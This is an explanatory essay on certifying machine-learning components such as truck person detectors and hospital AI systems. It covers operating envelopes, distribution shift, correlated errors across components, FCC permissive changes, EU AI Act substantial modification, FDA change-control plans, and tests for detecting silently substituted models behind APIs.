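The simplest remedy is to state in the certificate the conditions under which the detector may be used. Agogino and colleagues describe this range of conditions, or envelope, through parameters, the variables that characterise the component's inputs. For the detector, these might be light level, camera height, distance, vehicle speed and clothing. Blum and colleagues' results would justify excluding the Philips machine from the mammography AI's envelope, at least until the AI's maker had retrained it.

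An envelope protects people only from conditions that somebody thought to list. An engineer who specified light, distance and speed but forgot clothing would have approved the dark track on which two cars did not respond to the reflective strips. The integrator must also be able to tell whether the host stays within the envelope, which is harder for a changing condition such as fog than for camera height, which can be measured once.

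An envelope also doesn't specify how often each permitted condition occurs. The day test and the night warehouse in the earlier example could both fall within the same envelope, with miss rates of 0.29 and 1.62 percent. The certificate could instead give the miss rate for the worst permitted condition. That would protect every host, but an integrator with a well-lit building would have to design for a 2 percent miss rate even though its own rate is close to 0.1 percent.

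### Publishing results by condition

A certificate could instead follow Hamlet and colleagues' data sheet and list the miss rate for each condition. The integrator could then easily calculate its overall miss rate and see which conditions matter. If dim light accounts for 1.60 percentage points of a truck maker's 1.62 percent miss rate, the company may decide that a lamp is the best safety investment.

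The method assumes that the rate within each condition stays the same in a new host, but it often won't if the conditions are broad. *Component-Based Software Development* warns that averages over a few large classes can make such calculations inaccurate. For example, the 2 percent for dim light might be an average of 0.5 percent at dusk and 8 percent in near-darkness, from a test where four out of five dim images showed dusk. If the night warehouse is nearly dark whenever it is dim, its true rate is 6.42 percent, but the integrator's calculation still gives 1.62 percent.

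Finer conditions reduce this error but need far more testing. Five light levels, four kinds of clothing, four postures and three distances make 240 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 0.1 percent in each would take about 720,000 independent tests without a miss. Dividing the raw inputs instead of using named conditions requires many more tests. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) applies the weighted sum to a toy problem with two numbers as input and divides the possible inputs into 62,500 cells (250 × 250). A third number, divided as finely, would bring the total to more than 15 million, and a camera image contains over a million numbers.

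*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) suggests testing only the most common cells, enough of them to cover most of the expected use. This is a reasonable way to estimate the average, but it is a weak test of safety because it leaves out rare situations, where the detector may be most likely to fail.

The integrator's estimates of each condition's share of encounters are uncertain too. Hamlet and colleagues noted that users can usually estimate only how often broad classes of input occur. If the truck maker knows only that dim light accounts for between 70 and 90 percent of encounters, the miss rate lies between 1.43 and 1.81 percent. This range is tolerable, and Tunctürk and colleagues likewise found that uncertainty about the mix mattered less than uncertainty about the models in their illustrative case. Their method carries both uncertainties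 through to the result, which seems better than reporting a single figure. But adjusting the shares cannot correct for a condition missing from the list or for a camera that makes every condition look different.

### Testing again at the customer's site

Wong et al. and Patel et al. both recommend that hospitals validate a model locally before relying on it. For the truck, this could mean 300 staged approaches in the customer's warehouse. A detector with the laboratory's miss rate of 0.29 percent would miss about one of them, and a detector with a miss rate of 1.62 percent would miss about five, so the test would usually reveal the difference. It would also reveal a badly mounted camera, which laboratory results could not show.

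A test of this size is a poor measure of performance in rare situations. If 1 percent of encounters involve someone kneeling behind a pallet, only three of the 300 approaches would include such a person. A detector that misses 30 percent of those people would still detect all three about a third of the time. Testers can stage more of the rare cases they know about. A test in June also can't cover winter coats or low winter sun.

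Kidd and Spivey point out that test organisations use standardised mannequins, which may encourage developers to build systems that recognise the mannequin better than the variety of real people. They recommend varying the mannequins' clothing.

Monitoring after installation can extend the test, but it detects false alarms much more easily than misses. In the second part of their study, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect care. It ranked cases as well as before, with an area under the curve of 0.98. But at the threshold the team had set on 2016 data, it would have recalled 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, both above target. The team noticed within about two weeks and reset the threshold.

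A fall in the number of cancers found would have been much harder to notice. Only 73 of the 9,266 cases were screen-detected cancers, and the results varied a lot from week to week. In the earlier part of the study, the team had followed women for 39 months to find the cancers that screening had missed. Missed detections on a truck are similarly hard to notice. The driver will complain about needless stops on the first day, but if the system misses a person who then steps aside, nobody will know unless somebody records and reviews the video.

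### Detecting unfamiliar inputs while running

The National Academies distinguish two jobs for a monitor that slows the truck in untested conditions. One is checking whether the system is inside its envelope, for example by measuring the light. The other is *novelty detection*, or looking for unfamiliar things within the envelope.

Novelty detectors compare the network's internal description of a new image with its descriptions of the training images. This can fail because, as the National Academies explain, a network learns to represent only the features that its training task requires. If all the people in the training images wore plain clothes, the network may never have learned to represent reflective strips. It may then miss a person wearing them, and the novelty detector can fail for the same reason, classifying the person as ordinary background.

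To measure a monitor's error rates, engineers hold back some unfamiliar inputs during training, then count how many of these it flags and how many familiar inputs it flags by mistake. The first figure holds in service only if the unfamiliar inputs encountered there resemble those held back, and nobody can verify that before deployment. Peper and colleagues' confidence check, for example, has clear results only for strong shifts. A certificate that relies on a monitor would need to give both error rates and describe the unfamiliar inputs used in the test.

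The false-alarm rate has to be very low because the monitor runs all the time. If it checks one image per second and wrongly flags 1 percent of familiar ones, the truck slows down needlessly 288 times in an eight-hour shift. Cutting the rate to 0.01 percent reduces that to about three, but a less sensitive monitor will also miss more unfamiliar scenes.

Some shifts can't be detected from any single image. Every picture from the night warehouse may resemble ones the laboratory tested, since it tested dim light too, and only the proportion of dim images has changed. A monitor that keeps statistics over days could detect this. It could also have detected the Philips machine's low scores without anyone knowing which women had cancer, although it couldn't have shown whether the women were healthier or the AI was missing tumours. To find out, somebody has to examine a sample of the cases and establish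 the right answers.

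## When separately certified components work together

Distribution shift can also start inside the product. When one component's output is another's input, a change to the first alters what the second receives, even if the building, the camera and the people stay the same.

Radio engineers face a simpler version of this problem when two approved transmitters work at once. Texas Instruments (2019) tells buyers of one of its modules that it has not evaluated the module for simultaneous transmission, because it cannot know which combination an integrator will choose. The integrator has to evaluate the combination, but gets a lot of help. Under FCC (2023) guidance, module makers' instructions must include test modes for transmitting alone and alongside others. For human exposure, Texas Instruments relays a simple distance rule, under which certified modules can go into a mobile host without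 further testing if all antennas that transmit at once are more than 20 centimetres apart. For interference, the check in the FCC's integration guide is sufficient, according to a separate FCC (2023) presentation. The European standards body ETSI also has a guide for multi-radio products, which uses each radio's existing assessment as the starting point for identifying what the combination still needs.

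This extra work stays small because mixed signals appear at predictable frequencies whenever both transmitters are on. A short measurement is enough to find them and check their power against a legal limit. But two learned components may interact badly on one input in ten thousand, and there is no formula for predicting which input.

### Four systems in one hospital

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, describes a hypothetical hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. Each system has passed its own assessment and works acceptably when used alone.

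| System | Task | What it receives from another system |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery | Nothing |
| B | Suggests anaesthetic doses during surgery | A's risk rating |
| C | Warns ward staff when a patient deteriorates after surgery | A's risk class, which sets the alarm threshold |
| D | Helps to allocate beds and plan discharges | C's estimate of the chance of deterioration |

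A's vendor then releases a routine update, recalibrated on a larger and more recent group of patients. The new version is more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of change in advance, so the update probably doesn't need a new assessment under EU law. But B and C may now receive scores outside the range used to validate them, and C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

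Schnurr gives no figures, but invented ones show how this could happen. Suppose C treats anyone above 10 percent as high-risk, and the old version of A gave many patients over 80 a score of 12 percent when their true risk was 6. C gave these patients sensitive alarms and did well on them in validation. The new version of A correctly gives them 6 percent, so C relaxes their alarms and warns the staff later. A simple range check on C's input would not catch the problem, because 6 percent is an ordinary score.

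All four certificates are still true. A's certificate supports the claim that the new version estimates risk accurately. B's and C's certificates support claims about doses and alarms when the risk scores resemble those used in their validation, and D's certificate similarly depends on C's output resembling what D was validated on. Nobody has certified that A's current scores meet B's and C's conditions, that the hospital's information system delivers the right score at the right time, or that patients do well under all four systems together.

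It is also unclear who should check. A's vendor may not know which products use its score, and C's vendor may not know that A has changed. The hospital knows both facts but probably lacks the validation data. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) calls such a dependence "behavioral coupling" and says it does not appear in any manifest, the file where developers list a program's parts.

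### Errors passed down a chain

Suppose each of four components gives a correct output for 95 percent of patients. If their errors are independent, all four are correct for 0.95⁴, or 81.5 percent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, show that this product is too pessimistic for a chain whose components tend to fail on the same cases. Without any assumption about how the errors overlap, the share of patients for whom everything works is at least

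p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ − 3

which here is 80 percent. The guarantee weakens quickly for less reliable components. With four at 75 percent, it is zero.

These formulas need each component's success rate on the inputs the others actually send. C's 95 percent came from tests with the old version of A, so somebody has to measure it again after the update.

Improving an upstream component can make the whole system worse. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) called this a "self-defeating improvement" in *Fixes That Fail* and demonstrated it on a detection system like one a self-driving car might use. One model compared the two images from a stereo camera and estimated how far each point shifted between them. Nearby points shift most, so the shifts give a three-dimensional picture of the scene. Two other models used that picture to find cars and pedestrians.

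The team replaced the first model with one that had a lower average error (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors to work with it. They tried two detector designs and scored them by average precision, where 100 is perfect. The score for detecting cars fell from 39.9 to 38.8 with the first design and from 33.6 to 32.8 with the second. The score for pedestrians fell from 34.4 to 27.6 with the first design. With the second, it barely changed, but pedestrian detection got worse on a measure based on a view of the scene from above.

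The new model was better at nearby points but worse at distant ones, and most cars are fairly far away. The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the team scored only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model had improved. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the detector having also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When they trained the detector on nearby pedestrians only, the new model raised the first design's score from 30.5 to 34.2, which was still no better than the original combination's 34.4.

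The losses for cars are small and come from one dataset. But Wu and colleagues could retrain the detectors after the change, whereas the hospital can't retrain C without making it a different model from the one certified.

Wu and colleagues also describe models whose errors cancel out. If two upstream models err in opposite ways, a downstream model can learn to use that pattern, and correcting one upstream model then removes information the downstream model relied on.

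### Shared blind spots

Errors that coincide do less damage in a chain, because two mistakes about the same patient spoil one case instead of two, but they do more damage when one component backs up another. A truck might have two person detectors and stop if either one reports somebody. Each misses 1 percent of people. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person 0.01 percent of the time, or once in 10,000 encounters. If half of each detector's misses are shared, the figure is 0.5 percent, or once in 200. The second detector then only halves the miss rate, although assuming independence would lead one to expect a hundredfold reduction. Both detectors could be correctly certified at a 1 percent miss rate in either case.

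Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this overlap for language models that carried out retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy. Two copies of one model worked in sequence on 6,000 tasks, and ordinary code scored the results. One copy failed on 39.4 percent of tasks and the other on 37.2 percent. If these failures had been independent, both copies would have failed on 14.6 percent of tasks. Both failed on 36.3 percent, which is 90 percent of the tasks on which at least one copy failed.

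Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap in failures only slightly. Even with a model from another company, both agents failed on 79 percent of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Some of this overlap may come from errors passed from the first agent to the second, but the team also found strong overlap when the agents never saw each other's work.

Better models may share more errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even those from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between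 the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

None of these figures transfers directly to person detectors. A detector that misses a person can give only one wrong answer, so Kim and colleagues' measure would always be 100 percent. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a closer case, a 2026 study by McDonnell et al. of small classifiers for network intrusions and hospital readmissions. In that study, joint errors were 3.53 times as common as independence would predict, and the correlation between errors was 0.612. For the truck's two detectors, the multiplier gives a joint miss rate of 0.035 percent, but the correlation gives 0.62 percent, so the integrator can't borrow a figure for the overlap from another system. It has to test its own pair on the same people. As with the landing system, showing a rate below 0.01 percent would take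 about 30,000 independent encounters, in this case with no joint misses.

There is also some physical evidence of shared failures, since the reflective strips in Kidd and Spivey's night-time tests caused cars from two manufacturers to fail. Improving one model doesn't necessarily reduce the number of cases that every model gets wrong. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) describes a dataset on which one model's error fell by 2.5 percent with no net improvement on those cases.

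### Reactions that change later inputs

The hospital's update could also start a feedback loop. A's vendor recalibrated it on recent patients, some of whom may have been in hospitals where a high score already led to extra caution. Suppose a group of patients has a 10 percent risk of complications under ordinary care, and sensitive alarms cut this to 4 percent. The records show 4 percent, so the new version of A scores the group as low-risk. C then relaxes the alarms and the risk climbs back towards 10 percent, even though A correctly predicted the outcomes in its data and C correctly followed A's score. Because A predicts outcomes over 30 days, the harm would take at least a month to show fully in the records.

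Updates also affect the people who use a model. Doctors who use a diagnostic model learn when to trust it. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), the joint performance of people and model can drop after an update until the users have adjusted. A doctor who works at two hospitals with different versions of a system may also wrongly expect one version to behave like the other. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) raises the same concern about drivers of semi-autonomous cars. A more accurate person detector could therefore make a truck more dangerous for a few weeks if it fails where the driver has learned to rely on it.

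*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further, arguing that claims about a component's safety mean little without a context of use, which includes the people and organisations around the component. Like the earlier objection to "safe" parts, this argument does not rule out certifying a miss rate under stated conditions.

### When guarantees do combine

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two AI agents can together do something forbidden that neither can do alone. The proof needs only three capabilities: one held by each agent, and a forbidden third that those two produce when combined. For example, suppose one agent can read medical records but not send messages, and another can send messages but not read records. Neither agent can leak the records alone, but a system that combines their abilities can.

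Spera acknowledges that the observation is old and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6 percent contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. The theorem shows that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole, but some specific guarantees do combine.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) shows how separately certified components can work together in a simulated car that must brake before it gets too close to the car ahead. Three sensors measure the distance. The radar's supplier guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's supplier guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned model, has no guarantee. The car acts on the median of the three readings.

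If the radar and laser are both within half a metre of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. A wildly wrong camera reading falls at one end, which leaves an accurate reading in the middle. The team checked this argument with proof software, so it didn't need to test the car's distance estimates where both guarantees hold. Both held in 35 percent of the simulated situations, and the team could use all its testing time on the other 65 percent.

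Vin and colleagues then combine the evidence with two rules. For guarantees that cover separate conditions, they take a weighted average. If the distance is certain to be accurate in 35 percent of situations and tests show at least 93 percent in the rest, the total is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.93, or about 95.5 percent. For guarantees that must all hold, such as accurate distances and working brakes, they use

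p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

If the brakes work at least 99 percent of the time, the result is about 94.5 percent. This rule is safe however the failures overlap.

After eight hours of simulated testing, the proven success rate was 91.55 percent without the supplier guarantees and 94.59 percent with them. Fifteen minutes of testing with the guarantees gave a stronger result than eight hours without them. In a second example, which used a drone that flies along a wall, the guarantees roughly halved the upper limit on the failure rate, from 0.39 to 0.19 percent. Writing the proofs for the car by hand took a lot of time, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes.

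This is the best case so far for reusing component evidence, since an integrator gets a stronger result from the same amount of testing. But the guarantees come from conventional sensors, and the method works in those sensors' rated conditions because it can ignore the learned camera. Vin and colleagues assumed that the suppliers' guarantees were true and did not address the difference between simulation and real roads. A person detector's certificate could supply a probability for the second rule, but only for conditions like those in its tests.

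Other proposals show that a combination rule can easily go wrong. *GenOS* (2026), on AI systems that write code, proves that two neighbouring certificates can be joined only if they use the same definition of which intermediate outputs count as equivalent. Their error bounds are then added together. The hospital's A and C fail this condition, because A's vendor treats the new scores as a better version of the old ones, while C raises different alarms in response to them. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao suggests giving a pair of voting models the lower of their two robustness scores, so 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.6. Zhao calls this conservative, but the true figure could be as low as 0.4 if the pair is right only when both models are. In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still described combining component evidence into a claim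 about the system as the central scientific problem.

### Fallbacks, stable outputs and repeated tests

An integrator can limit the damage with a fallback that doesn't depend on the other components. C could sound an alarm whenever a patient's blood oxygen falls below a fixed level, regardless of A's score. If the hospital set that level too high, it would bring back the false alarms that A's risk classes were meant to reduce, and if it set the level too low, the alarm would catch only severe cases. On a truck, the fallback could be a laser scanner, although thick fog could blind both the scanner and the camera.

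Vendors could also keep their outputs stable. Wu and colleagues suggest calibration, which means that among patients with a score of 10 percent, about 10 percent have the predicted outcome. If the old version of A had been calibrated for elderly patients, the update would have changed their scores much less. But two calibrated models can disagree about individuals, and a model that gives every patient the average risk is calibrated but useless to C. A's vendor could promise that no update will move more than, say, 2 percent of patients into another risk class, but that promise would sometimes prevent the vendor from correcting a serious error.

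The most convincing check is to test the whole chain again after any upstream change. The hospital could run both versions of A on the same past patients' records, pass the scores to C and compare the alarms. Bhardwaj and colleagues' results show how much such a test can add. In one of their systems, all four agents succeeded on 53.3 percent of 717 tasks. Using results from only single agents and pairs, their method could guarantee 24.6 percent. Adding data on groups of three raised this to 41.2 percent.

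Repeated testing is expensive. If each of the four vendors releases four updates a year, the hospital has to run 16 tests. *QUIVER* (2026) proposes giving each link a "drift budget", a measured limit on how much the upstream output can change before the downstream component is likely to perform worse. Engineers then repeat the downstream tests only when a change exceeds the budget. In the experiments, the budgets ranged from zero to practically unlimited, so testing every link equally often would waste effort on some and test others too rarely. Replaying old records can't reveal a loop, because those patients have already been treated. To find one, the hospital would have to introduce the update gradually and watch the results.

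The hospital would also need to know which versions it had tested together. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* recommends a "lockfile", which fixes the exact version of every part. The four systems could then be prevented from running in an untested combination, much as a split radio module does not transmit until it has verified both halves. This would work only if A's vendor let the hospital postpone the update, and elderly patients would continue to get the less accurate score until the tests were finished.

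## Changes after which the certificate no longer applies

The hospital can tell when a vendor has changed something because it fixes the version of every part, but somebody must still decide whether the certificate for the old version covers the new one. If a certificate covered only exact copies, known faults and security holes would stay in place until a laboratory had repeated its tests. Regulators of radios, AI systems and medical devices therefore let makers make some changes to a certified product. They differ in what they compare the changed product with, and in whether a maker can get a change approved before making it.

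### Classes of change in a radio

An FCC certificate covers every unit identical to the tested sample. eCFR's *Equipment Authorization Procedures* defines "identical" as the same within the variation that mass production normally causes. Two Wi-Fi modules from the same factory may differ slightly in power and still count as identical.

For deliberate changes, 47 CFR 2.1043 defines three classes of *permissive change*, which the maker can make under the existing certificate:

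| Type of change | What happens to the transmitter | What the certificate holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | No characteristic reported to the FCC gets worse | Nothing |
| Class II | A reported characteristic gets worse but still meets the rules | File test results and wait for acceptance before selling |
| Class III | New software takes the frequency range, modulation or maximum power outside the approved values, or changes the circumstances in which the radio operates | File test results and wait for acceptance before loading the software |
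| Not permissive | The maker changes the circuits that set the frequency or modulate the signal, or raises the maximum power rating | Apply for a new certificate |

Class III applies only to software-defined radios, in which software controls properties such as frequency and power. Software that doesn't affect the radio emissions needs no filing, and anyone may install it.

Engineers can usually determine the class of a change by measuring the modified transmitter and comparing the results with the figures in the original application, then with the legal limits. The FCC has no procedure for approving a deterioration in advance, but a maker can get a wide range of frequencies and power levels approved at the start. The certificate then still applies after a software change that stays within that range and doesn't otherwise affect the emissions or the circumstances of operation.

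### Substantial modification in the EU

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change to a system already on the market is a *substantial modification* if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alters the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment.

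The concept of substantial modification comes from older EU product law. Schnurr explains that the Commission's *Blue Guide*, its handbook on product rules, treats a modified product as new if three criteria are met: the original risk assessment did not foresee the change to its performance, purpose or type; the hazard has changed or the risk has increased; and somebody makes the product available again. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Even after a substantial modification, the manufacturer needn't repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect.

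The word "affects" is awkward because it covers improvements as well as degradations. Under the FCC rules, an engineer can immediately put an improvement in Class I. Accuracy is one of the AI Act's requirements, and retraining a detector so that it misses fewer people also "affects" its accuracy. The Blue Guide's reference to increased risk suggests that a pure improvement should not count, but few updates to a trained model are pure improvements.

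Planning helps more here than under the FCC's rules, because a change that the initial assessment covered is not a substantial modification. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. A company could describe its future updates in very general terms and hope never to need another assessment. The assessor would then have to be satisfied with every version that fits the description, which is hard before any of them exist.

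Article 43(4) explicitly protects planned changes in systems that continue to learn after sale. A frozen detector that its maker retrains once a year doesn't learn in service, so the maker would have to rely on the more general words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23). Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but its AI Office was still preparing them in June 2026. The rules for high-risk systems also don't apply until late 2027 or 2028, so for now any answer about whether a particular update is a substantial modification is an interpretation of the text.

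### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has gone furthest in approving changes in advance. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized it to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI (2024) describes three parts. The company lists the specific modifications it intends to make. It sets out a protocol for making them, including how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, both separately and together. The modified device must keep the same intended use. If a retrained version fails the tests in the protocol, the company can't release it under the plan.

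A plan for the person detector might allow the maker to retrain it twice a year on new warehouse images, and to release each new version only if the miss rate has not risen in any listed lighting condition. The authority would be approving a method for producing new versions as well as the current one. This would commit it to more than certifying a fixed product does, but to much less than the FDA's earlier attempt to certify whole companies, because the plan specifies the changes and the tests.

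The protocol's weak point is its test set, because an authority that approves a plan with a poor test set also approves in advance any bad update that the test set fails to catch.

### Five changes to the person detector

The American rules apply to a person detector for trucks only by analogy, because it is neither a radio nor a medical device. The table gives the closest match.

| Change | FCC method | EU AI Act | FDA-style plan |
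|---|---|---|---|
| New camera driver | No filing if the images stay the same | Maintenance if compliance is unaffected | Probably unnecessary |
| Compression for a cheaper chip | New test results | Disputed unless planned | Possible |
| Different alarm threshold | No filing within an approved range | Disputed unless planned | Possible within a stated range |
| Retraining on a customer's footage | New certificate | Disputed unless planned | Possible |
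| Use as a burglar alarm | Outside the conditions of use | Substantial modification | Not possible |

**The camera driver** is the software that passes images from the sensor to the model. If a new version fixes a crash and delivers exactly the same images at the same speed, the certificate should still apply. Engineers can check this by running recorded sensor data through both versions and comparing pixels and timing. If the new driver also sharpens the image or changes the exposure, the update is no longer minor. The software upgrade to X-ray equipment that tripled an unchanged AI's recall rate was a change of this kind.

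**Compression** makes a model smaller, either by storing its internal numbers less precisely (*quantisation*) or by removing some of them (*pruning*). The compressed model on the new chip is not the one the laboratory tested, even though the detector has the same purpose and no new training images, and the maker will probably report almost the same accuracy. Schnurr includes distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, among the changes that can alter a system's risks. It is sensible to treat compression like an FCC Class II change and retest everything it could have made worse, though how much testing that involves is disputed.

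**The alarm threshold** is a rare case where a laboratory can test a detector's worst case. Suppose the model gives each image a score from 0 to 1 and reports a person above a threshold of 0.5. An image that scores 0.7 triggers the alarm at a threshold of 0.6 and at any lower one. Raising the threshold therefore cannot reduce misses, and lowering it cannot reduce false alarms. A laboratory that wants to permit any setting from 0.4 to 0.6 can measure misses at 0.6 and false alarms at 0.4. For the same images, no setting in between will produce more of either.

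Without an approved range, it is unclear whether the certificate still applies after a customer changes a setting. Schnurr describes an employer who uses the vendor's own settings page to lower the score at which a recruitment system shortlists candidates. The system's risks may change even though nobody has altered the code or the training data. If a vendor gives a detector a threshold slider that runs from 0 to 1, it has arguably foreseen that customers will move the slider, but it may not have tested the detector at 0.95.

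**Retraining on the customer's footage** can change every number in the model. If the customer or the truck maker retrains it without the detector maker and the result is a substantial modification, that company becomes the provider of a new high-risk system under Article 25(1)(b). Whether retraining counts as a substantial modification is disputed. Schnurr treats routine retraining on recent data of the same kind as a borderline case and recommends generally keeping routine changes outside the regime, partly so that companies aren't afraid to improve their products.

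A good argument against applying that leniency here is that footage from one warehouse is a narrow sample, and a model that adapts to it may get worse at handling things the warehouse doesn't contain. The new version could be safer than the original in that building but more dangerous elsewhere. FDA plans can include local modifications, which differ between sites, so a certificate could in principle do the same. It would have to limit each retrained version to the site whose footage produced it, so fifty customers would mean fifty detectors to test.

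**The burglar alarm** is the clearest case, even though its model is identical to the certified one. Its intended purpose has changed, which is enough to end the certificate's coverage under the AI Act, and an FDA plan can't permit such a change either. The test images showed workers who had no reason to hide. Burglars may crawl, cover their faces or wait until the lights are off, so the alarm's buyer can learn very little from the certified miss rate. Schnurr notes that a changed purpose can also take a system out of the high-risk category. In that case the law might not require a new assessment of the alarm, but the old certificate still wouldn't cover it.

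### The same average with different mistakes

Compression and retraining are hard to judge because average accuracy can hide most of their effect. If a laboratory tests the original detector and its compressed version on the same 10,000 people, each might miss 100, or 1 percent. Yet the compressed version could miss 40 people whom the original found and find 40 whom the original missed.

If those 40 are a random mixture, perhaps the change is not a concern. But suppose that 200 of the 10,000 people were kneeling. The original missed 10 of them, and the compressed version misses the same 10 plus the 40 new ones. The miss rate for kneeling people has risen from 5 to 25 percent, although the overall miss rate has not changed.

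Measurements on real models show both parts of this pattern. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) compared large language models with their quantised versions. Accuracy on standard tests barely changed, but many answers flipped from right to wrong and a similar number flipped from wrong to right. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) examined pruned image classifiers and found that the damage was concentrated in a small share of images. Many of these images were unusual or hard for people to label. The pruned models were also more sensitive to noise and blur, so a compressed detector might pass a test on clean images but do worse when the lens is dirty.

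Retraining can change how a model behaves even when the training data stay the same. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The resulting models did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed more on harder tests. For models that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, the harder test used images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Similarly, a detector maker that retrains its model could get the same score as before on the laboratory's test but a different result on a customer's truck.

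None of these experiments used a person detector, so a truck maker can't use them to predict how many new misses to expect. But they show that unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that a certificate still applies. A better rule would limit the number of people whom the old version found and the new one misses. Checking this adds little work, since the laboratory can run both versions on the same images. Engineers can also look at all 40 newly missed people and see that they are kneeling.

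### Models that a supplier can change from a distance

All of this depends on somebody knowing that the model has changed. A detector inside a sealed camera changes only when someone installs an update. But many suppliers run the model on their own servers, and the host sends data over a network and gets back an answer. A truck should probably not need a network connection to stop, but a warehouse could use such a service for slower jobs, such as checking footage for blocked exits. The supplier can replace the model overnight while the host, its software and the product name stay the same.

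In an early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested how well the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 could distinguish prime numbers from composite ones. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The team could compare the two versions because OpenAI had published them under separate labels. OpenAI would have moved a customer using the general name from the March version to the June one.

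The change may also be one that the supplier doesn't announce. When a developer publishes a model's weights (its internal numbers), other companies can sell access to it, and a company can save money by quietly serving a quantised copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check. The tester runs the published model on its own computer, sends the same prompts to the service and collects several answers from each. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so two honest copies won't give identical answers. The test therefore compares the two collections as wholes:

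difference = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers within a set, and the result is close to zero. A simple measure of similarity, which counts the positions where two texts match, worked well. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting the changes the team had introduced, such as quantisation. The team then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Answers from 11 of the services didn't match those from the published weights.

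A mismatch means that test results for the published model don't automatically apply to the service. It doesn't prove bad faith or even lower quality, since an unusual setting or a software bug could also cause it.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed that tests based on text alone struggle to detect a substitute model if it is a quantised copy or if the supplier uses it for only some requests. Tests do better when the service also reports the probabilities the model gave to possible words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used these probabilities to detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Its method needed only a single word or word fragment of output, which made it about 1,000 times cheaper than earlier ones, so a customer could afford to run it every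 day.

A remote person detector that returns only "yes" or "no" would give a tester very little information, so its certificate could require the supplier to return the numerical score as well. The integrator could then regularly send a few hundred stored images and compare the scores with those recorded at certification, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. A dishonest supplier might recognise the stored images, so some of the images sent would have to be new.

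Split radio modules solve a similar problem with much more certainty, because they check that the FCC approved their two halves together before they transmit. A statistical test finds a substitution only after the host has started relying on it. Cai and colleagues discuss a closer equivalent to the radio check, the *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that can prove to an outsider which software it is running. A host could compare this proof with a fingerprint of the model in the certificate and refuse to act on answers that arrive without a match. The fingerprint would have to include the steps that prepare the input, because otherwise it would still match if a supplier shrank the images without changing the model.

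### A general-purpose model with one job

Suppose the truck maker replaces the narrow detector with a licensed general-purpose model that can interpret images, and prompts it to answer only "person" or "no person". From the outside, this system looks just like a narrow AI component. But adding one sentence to the prompt, such as "ignore people behind a barrier", could change whom it reports without any change to the model.

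The EU's test for substantial modification works badly for general-purpose systems because it needs an assessed starting point. Schnurr observes that these systems usually have none, since nobody has assessed them for an intended purpose. Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act deals with part of the problem. A company that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk becomes its provider and must have it assessed, even if the company makes no technical change to the model. In Schnurr's example, a company does this by building a recruiting tool that sends job descriptions and CVs to a general-purpose system with a prepared prompt.

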